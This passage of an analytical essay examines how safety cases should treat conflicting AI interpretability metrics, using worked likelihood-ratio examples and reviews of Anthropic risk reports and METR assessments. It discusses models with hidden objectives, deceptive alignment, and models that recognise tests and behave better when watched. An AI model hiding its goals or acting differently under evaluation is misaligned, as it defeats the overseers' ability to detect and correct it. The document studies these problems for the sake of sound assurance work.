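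Choosing a faithfulness metric can also involve an unstated value judgment. An applicant may learn less about which errors are worth correcting from a credit notice that scores well on sufficiency than from one that scores well on comprehensiveness.

But the choice of which property to measure can depend on the user even when the property itself doesn't. Jacobs and Wallach note that sitting height may matter more than standing height for someone in a wheelchair. Anyone can still measure either height correctly or incorrectly, and a kitchen designer's purpose determines only which one to measure. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are also separate properties that don't depend on the user, so the credit notice is better evidence that interpretability is several properties than that it is one property that depends on the user.

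Topic models are a stronger case because the reader's knowledge is part of what the test measures. Even so, "readable to financial journalists who have to label topics" is a definite property, and a researcher can measure it badly. For example, the score might change whenever someone selects a new sample of test passages, and that instability doesn't benefit any user.

This view is also easy to abuse. Shanklin and colleagues cite work on how ambiguity in explanations lets providers choose ones that are hard to contest. Someone who names the purpose only after seeing the scores could similarly choose a metric that is hard to contest.

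### Observations that would favour each view

If interpretability is one property, metrics should agree more as researchers fix their known faults and average out noise. Correlations between metrics that use largely different methods should rise towards the maximum their reliabilities allow. This should happen among similar models as well as very different ones, although a narrow range of interpretability would lower that maximum. A model that scores well should also help people with many kinds of task.

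If interpretability is several properties rather than one, the correlations between metrics should form blocks. Metrics of the same property should agree with each other even when they use different methods, and agree less with metrics of other properties. The same blocks should appear in new sets of models. Researchers should also be able to find more interventions that, like the shuffled decoder, damage one property but not another.

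To show that the user matters, researchers have to find that the models rank differently for different users. Higher scores among experts aren't enough, because experts might do better with every model. Researchers could give the output of several topic models to financial journalists and philosophy students, have both groups label topics and sort an archive, and see whether the best model depends on the group, the task or both. Any change in ranking would also have to recur with new participants.

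The evidence so far favours the view that interpretability is several properties in disentanglement and input attribution. In both areas, researchers have built examples with known answers, and the metrics still conflict. Metrics of something narrower may well measure a single property. For example, Paulo and Belrose's fuzzing scores agreed fairly well with people's accuracy on the intruder test, although the two tests share a format. The interpretability of topic models plausibly depends on the user, but Hoyle and colleagues didn't compare groups of experts.

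How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Lin argues that using a language model to sort text only requires that it match a trusted standard, while claiming that it works like a human mind also requires interventions on the mechanism. By the same reasoning, showing that people can predict when a latent activates takes less evidence than showing that the latent explains a decision.

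Psychology is more useful here for its methods than as an example of good practice. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Why averaging the metrics doesn't settle the question

Averaging eight conflicting scores into one index is a good idea if the metrics measure the same property with independent errors, because the errors partly cancel. But if the metrics measure different properties, the weights used in the average can determine which model ranks as more interpretable.

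The ranking of the two image models that Locatello and colleagues compared by eye depends on how the metrics are combined. The FactorVAE scored 0.66 on MIG and 0.77 on DCI Disentanglement, and the DIP-VAE-I scored 0.33 and 0.94. The FactorVAE has the higher plain average, 0.715 to 0.635. But the DIP-VAE-I leads if MIG gets less than 34% of the weight, and averaging the models' ranks produces a tie.

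Equal weights aren't neutral either. The FactorVAE has the higher plain average because the gap between the models is wider on MIG than on DCI Disentanglement, and the size of each gap depends on how the metric's formula happens to spread its scores. The right weights depend on how much compactness matters compared with modularity, and users of these metrics already disagree about that.

Statistical methods can choose the weights, usually by finding the factor that explains the most variation across the metrics, but that factor may not be the property researchers want to measure. Researchers had extracted such factors from sets of language-model benchmarks and interpreted them as general capabilities. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a large public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor was apparently a proxy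 for model size. A statistical model that treated size as a separate cause of capability removed this factor and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an approach that extracted capabilities without allowing for measurement error.

An interpretability index based on a factor drawn from many SAE metrics might mostly reflect how large or sparse the SAEs are, which developers already know because they choose those settings. Karvonen and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores generally rose with dictionary size, and sparsity may account for much of the link that Wang and colleagues found between interpretability and steering.

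Strong correlations among an index's parts wouldn't rule this out. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency supports validity only if the theory of the construct predicts it. Averaging also keeps any error the parts share, so an average of the three circuit scores in Geng and colleagues' study would still rank the worse circuit higher whenever all three scores did.

Some indices are useful even though their parts measure different things. Socioeconomic status combines income, wealth, education and occupation, and Jacobs and Wallach point out that income alone would rank a wealthy artist with a low income too low. Social scientists can test such an index by whether it predicts outcomes that didn't go into it, such as health. Researchers could justify the weights in an interpretability index in the same way, for instance by testing whether it predicts how often auditors find faults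 deliberately planted in a model. If it did, it would be a validated predictor of success at that kind of audit, whether or not its parts measured a single property.

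## How a safety case should treat interpretability measurements that conflict

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to act on its interpretability measurements even when they conflict, whereas a researcher can publish both results and leave the question open. Engineers set out the reasoning behind such decisions in a safety case. Following earlier work, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The practice first became formal in the UK and has since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine learning in cars. Engineers start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system goes out of use.

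### Claims, arguments and evidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) develop part of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. It consists of claims (statements about the world), evidence (data that supports a claim) and arguments (the inferences that connect them).

A safety case might include the claim that a developer will take its AI system offline within a day if the case no longer holds. The evidence might be a successful test of the emergency procedure. That test supports the claim only if it resembled a real emergency, so the safety case lists this assumption as a separate side-claim, where a critic can find it. A critic might respond that executives under pressure wouldn't follow the procedure.

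Developers usually bring interpretability metrics into a safety case through substitution, which means replacing a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess. A developer may want to claim that auditors could discover a model's hidden objective, a goal it pursues without showing it, by reading the model's features. It is much easier to measure how well a language model can predict when those features activate. To use that measurement as support for the original claim, the developer needs a side-claim that high-scoring features let auditors find hidden objectives. Most of the evidence against interpretability metrics bears on side-claims like this one.

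### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds by which part is in doubt. Suppose a developer claims that a model's features are readable enough to reveal a hidden objective, and cites an automated interpretability score of 0.9.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | A measurement that would have this effect |
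|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Auditors read the features and fail to find an objective that the developer planted in a copy of the model |
| Undermining | The evidence | The score drops to 0.6 when someone draws new test passages |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | A network with random weights also scores 0.9 |

The same conflicting result can rebut the claim, undermine the score or undercut the argument, depending on why it conflicts. Suppose people do badly on the features that scored 0.9. Their result rebuts the claim if they are the auditors who would do the real work and the task resembles that work. It undermines the score if it leads the developer to discover that the automated judge had seen the answers. It undercuts the argument if the judge predicted activations correctly by using patterns that people can't see, because the score is then accurate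 but the inference to human auditors fails.

The disagreement may also turn out not to be a defeater. Hoyle and colleagues found that people gave some topics low ratings because they didn't know the words. If the same thing happened here, the fault would be in the human test, and the developer could keep the automated score.

Each kind of defeater calls for a different response. A developer can respond to an undermining defeater by repeating the measurement with more passages and a better judge. Repeating the measurement doesn't help with an undercutting defeater, because if random networks also get the same score, getting it again adds no support for the claim. The developer would have to find different evidence or make a weaker claim, such as that a language model can predict when the features activate. If the defeater is rebutting, the developer may have to withdraw the claim or change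 the model.

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby. It requires developers to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or record it as a residual doubt and decide whether they can accept the risk. A developer who followed it could still release a model with conflicting interpretability results, but would have to mention the conflict.

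Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) later extended this approach to conflicts with outside evidence in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They ask developers to compare a safety case with information from elsewhere and show that any lack of consensus is "sufficiently explained". They tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. They found that looking for such disagreements was among the most valuable additions to current practice, partly because a conventional safety case may not reveal them. Deciding whether an explanation is sufficient still requires judgement.

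### A high score and a poor human result

Adding numbers to the invented case shows how much the diagnosis matters. Suppose that before any testing, the developer sees a 50% chance that the features are readable enough to reveal a hidden objective. In testing, the automated score is high, but people do poorly.

The strength of each result is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Say that 60% of models with sufficiently readable features get a high automated score, compared with 20% of other models. The ratio is 3. Say also that people do poorly on 20% of the readable models and 60% of the others, a ratio of 1/3. If the two results are independent once we know whether the claim is true, then

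final odds = prior odds × automated ratio × human ratio = 1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1

Odds of 1 mean 50% confidence, which is what the developer started with. The table shows how the confidence changes with the explanation of the conflict.

| What the developer assumes | Automated ratio | Human ratio | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results mean what they seem to | 3 | 1/3 | 50% |
| Unreadable models score as high as readable ones | 1 | 1/3 | 25% |
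| The human test used the wrong participants and is uninformative | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Both tests are uninformative | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The 25% in the second row assumes that random networks score as high as trained ones and are typical of unreadable models. They may not be typical, because the claim is about a trained model, and trained models with unreadable features might get high scores less often than random networks do. The ratio would then be somewhere above 1. But the random-network result removes the easiest reason for believing the ratio is 3, so the developer would need to give another.

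Two rows end at 50%, but they leave the developer in different positions. When both tests are informative, their results really do conflict, and explaining why could change confidence substantially. When neither test is informative, the disagreement needs no explanation, and the developer needs a new test. A safety case that reported only the final figure would hide this difference.

The table also shows how a developer could reach a favourable answer without misstating any result. A developer who looks hard for faults in the human test but doesn't run the random-network check may arrive at 75%, while a critic who does the opposite may arrive at 25%. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that writing a safety case is an example of motivated reasoning, because a developer may be trying to show that its system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. They recommend having people outside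 the company look for defeaters. Applying the same checks to every metric, whether or not its result is favourable, would also help.

#### Counting one result twice

Suppose the developer adds an automated fuzzing score to the automated detection score, and both are high. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying them gives 9. With the poor human result, the odds are 9 × 1/3 = 3, and confidence rises from 50% to 75%.

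That would be wrong if both scores came from the same pipeline, with the same passages, descriptions and judge. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The right-hand side is large if E₂ is much more likely given E₁ and the claim than given E₁ alone. Leaving the human result aside, confidence after the first high score is 75%. A fully independent second score would be high for 60% of readable models and 20% of others, so the overall probability of a high second score is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and confidence rises to 90%. If a model that does well on the first score is certain to do well on the second, both probabilities on the right-hand side are 1 and confidence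 stays at 75%.

Real scores from one pipeline are probably partly redundant. If 90% of readable models that score high on the first metric also score high on the second, compared with 60% of other models, the second score has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3. The two scores together have a ratio of 4.5, and adding the human result leaves confidence at 60%. To find the right figure for real metrics, a researcher would have to study how often the metrics make the same mistakes.

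#### How seriously to take the percentages

Practitioners mostly distrust such calculations. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite a set of interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone can reduce qualitative evidence to a single reliable number. Graydon and Holloway reviewed these methods and found that some can give implausible results, and that proponents usually illustrate the methods with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them for comparisons.

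The invented case needs only a comparison. Nobody knows whether the true ratio for an automated score is 3, but an undercutting defeater pushes it towards 1, and correlated scores add less than independent ones. These effects are large enough to change a decision.

### Rules for combining conflicting results

Diagnosing a conflict takes time, so a developer may prefer a rule that works without a diagnosis, but every available rule has a drawback.

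Averaging is the easiest way to handle conflicting measurements, but the result can be wrong. If the automated score is 0.9 and people's accuracy is 0.3, the average of 0.6 suggests moderately readable features. More likely, either the features are readable and the human test was poor, or the features are unreadable and the automated score was misleading. Averaging also assumes that the metrics measure one property, and a conflict is a reason to doubt that.

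Taking the worst result is more cautious, and it prevents anyone from improving a model's standing by adding a metric on which it scores well. But it also causes more false alarms. If five independent metrics each wrongly fail 10% of good models, 41% of good models will fail at least one of them. The least reliable metric also gets the most influence. Spurious correlation removal, for instance, ranked Chanin's perfect SAE below some trained ones, so a developer who took the worst result could have rejected the best SAE available. Frequent false alarms would also reduce safety by giving developers a reason to run fewer tests.

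A developer can instead fix the metric in advance. This prevents selective reporting, which can badly mislead readers even when every published number is true. Suppose a developer runs five independent automated tests and publishes only the best result. As in the invented case, readable models pass each test 60% of the time and unreadable ones 20%. At least one test will then come out high for 99% of readable models, but also for 67% of unreadable ones. A reader who knew only about the published test would apply a ratio of 3 and reach 75% confidence. The correct ratio, which accounts for all five tests, is about 1.5 and gives 60%.

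To be effective, the commitment has to specify the metric's settings as well as its name. Researchers have changed the ranking of candidates by changing the passages, the predictor, the replacement activations or the number of latents removed, so a developer who leaves these open can still choose among many results. Committing early is risky because the metric may turn out to be bad. A developer who had settled on spurious correlation removal in 2024 would have had to keep using it after Chanin's audit, or explain the change. A fixed metric also becomes a target, and under Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. A team could train SAEs that score well on the chosen test but are no more useful to auditors.

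Requiring agreement means using a claim only when different metrics support it. In the invented case, people do well on 80% of readable models and 40% of unreadable ones. If the two tests are independent, 48% of readable models and 8% of unreadable ones pass both, a ratio of 6. Agreement would therefore raise confidence that a model is readable from 50% to 86%, and 8% of unreadable models would get through instead of the 20% that pass the automated test. But 52% of readable models would fail at least one test. Unlike taking the worst result, this rule treats a split as inconclusive, so the developer may still argue for the claim on other grounds.

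Requiring two metrics to agree doesn't help if they share a method and make the same mistakes. If each test passes 20% of unreadable models and their mistakes are identical, 20% will still pass both. Geng and colleagues found that three circuit scores from the same runs could all agree and still be wrong. A safety case that requires agreement therefore needs to specify how different the metrics must be.

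The last option is to drop the proxy and test the claim directly. The developer trains copies of the model with planted objectives, gives them to auditors who don't know what was planted, and counts how often the features lead the auditors to the planted objective. This removes the substitution step and every defeater that applies to it. A fair test also needs some copies with nothing planted, since auditors who report an objective in every model would find all the real ones too. It also needs a comparison group of auditors without access to the features, because auditors might find the objective just by talking to the model.

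Direct tests take a lot of resources, and small ones leave much uncertainty. If auditors find eight of ten planted objectives, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. If so, the test result has its own undercutting defeater.

A developer can combine these rules. Automated scores take little effort to compute, so they can help a developer choose which SAE to give the auditors, and a mistake at that stage wastes effort without making the final claim false. A direct test that the developer specified beforehand is the strongest evidence of the five for the final claim. A developer who can't run one could require agreement between metrics that use different methods, each compared with a random network, and record any remaining conflict as a residual doubt.

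No standard requires any of this. Barrett, Fox and colleagues note that ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software set out how much assurance work is needed for each level of risk. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so developers decide for themselves how much to do.

### Interpretability in Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their models are. Anthropic structures its risk reports as numbered claims with supporting evidence, much like a safety case.

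In its 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model couldn't have undermined the company's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal whether a model has harmful goals. Exploratory interpretability investigations are one of at least six lines of support for this claim. Others include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, evaluations of its ability to commit sabotage, and exercises with model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave). The other lines would still support the claim if the interpretability evidence proved worthless.

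Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a more elaborate structure. It claims that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", and supports this with four subclaims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. Each subclaim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to conclude "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are at least partly independent. Independence also determines whether two automated scores together give a ratio of 9 or of 3.

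Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. In the system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic uses interpretability to check for this. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic no longer relies on whether the model mentions being tested. Its researchers look for signs of unspoken awareness in the model's internal activations, then suppress those activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

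Here the internal measurement checks the behavioural one. The two conflict when a model never mentions the test but shows internal signs of recognising it. This conflict is useful because it exposes an undercutting defeater, namely that good behaviour in the test may not carry over to real use. Researchers can investigate the defeater by suppressing the activations that represent awareness of the test. If behaviour gets worse, the original result was too favourable. If it stays the same, either awareness made no difference or the researchers missed some of the relevant activations, and they can't tell which from this result alone.

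Anthropic has disclosed some weaknesses in its evidence. Anthropic (2026) published an alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and amended it three days later to clarify that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. The August report raised the rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, while noting that the evidence might still support very low. Neither disclosure shows whether two interpretability measurements of the same model disagreed.

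Outside reviewers can catch some omissions. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the risk level for Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, but questioned some subclaims and asked for a deeper study of whether the model recognises when it is being tested.

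Reviewers who see only a developer's report can test its argument for gaps, but they have no way to discover a metric that the company computed and left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), for example, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. A list of every interpretability metric the developer ran, with the results, would make selective reporting much easier to detect.

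### A dispute over whether research has doubled in speed

The clearest recent example of conflicting measurements in a risk report concerns the pace of research at Anthropic, not interpretability. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when the company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

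METR (2026) had already criticized some of the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that the survey couldn't show much about risk because the sample was too small, the framing poor and the answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The missing answer is an undermining defeater, and the weak link between survey and risk is an undercutting one. Defeating an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, and METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own evaluations, indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

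The public August report said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

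In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic had nearly the same number but disagreed about which side of the threshold it fell on.

A separate assessment that METR published the same day shows why more data might not have settled the matter. It used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports these results:

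| Measurement | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of analysis. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the analyst's choices could put the result well above or well below the threshold.

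METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. In that case, the lower figure is a reason to doubt the higher one. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading, and the lower figure may be wrong. As when people and automated scores disagree, no one can interpret the conflict without knowing its cause.

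The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument untenable. Outsiders couldn't have known that the evidence they lacked pointed in one direction.

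In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up by about 12 times on average. This figure seems to conflict with the others but probably doesn't. Brinsa notes that it measures something different, since a researcher can set up experiments faster and still have to wait for a training run. A safety case that averaged 12 with 1.9 would be combining two different quantities.

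METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence was ambiguous but can't examine it themselves.

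Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra also notes that Anthropic had said in a securities filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it observes, so even a precise measurement of current speed might not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

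A threshold for interpretability would have the same problems. If a company promised to release a model only when its features scored above 0.8, the result could depend on the choice of passages, judge and latents, and the company might argue that 0.79 rounds up to 0.8. It would help to define the threshold in terms of specific choices and to say in advance what happens when reasonable choices give results on both sides of it.

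### Whether interpretability can carry a safety argument

A safety argument depends on an interpretability claim if the conclusion fails without it, whereas a claim that other evidence could replace only supports the argument. Researchers disagree about which role interpretability claims are ready for.

The argument for giving interpretability evidence the larger role is that the alternatives are weak. Barez and colleagues write that standard behavioural measures, such as training on human feedback and red-teaming, aren't robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but has other goals. If a model can recognise tests and adjust its behaviour, more tests of the same kind may add little. Evidence from inside the model could then be the only way to check for deception, and a safety case without it would lack evidence about the most serious risk. Anthropic's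 search for signs that Mythos recognised tests without saying so fits this reasoning, because the behavioural results are less trustworthy without that search.

The opposing view is that needing such evidence doesn't make the available evidence good enough. Barez and colleagues also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss. They warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they describe mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many. The conflicts between metrics strengthen this position, since a developer can't safely base a conclusion on a measurement whose sign may change with the choice of test.

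Barrett, Fox and colleagues show how demanding the larger role is. One fragment of their cyberattack case has seven components, all of which must hold, so 95% confidence in the fragment requires 99.3% in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If one of the seven were an interpretability claim held with 75% confidence, confidence in the fragment would drop to about 72%, and at 50% it couldn't exceed 50%. They add that a case might do better with several diverse arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments each had a 75% chance of being sound, and either was enough to support the claim, there would be a 94% chance that at least one was sound.

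Extending the invented case can show how much supporting evidence is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and auditors search its features and find nothing. If a hidden objective exists, auditors would find it 80% of the time when the features are readable enough and 10% of the time when they are not. Assume they never raise a false alarm.

| Confidence that the features are readable enough | Remaining chance of a hidden objective |
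|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 75% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 2.2% |

Even at 25% confidence, the audit lowers the risk somewhat, so conflicting metrics are no reason for a developer to leave it out. But certainty about the features would still leave a risk of 2.2%. For interpretability alone to bring the risk below 1%, auditors would have to find about 91% of hidden objectives. To show that rate with 95% confidence, they would have to find 32 planted objectives in a row, each as hard to find as a real one.
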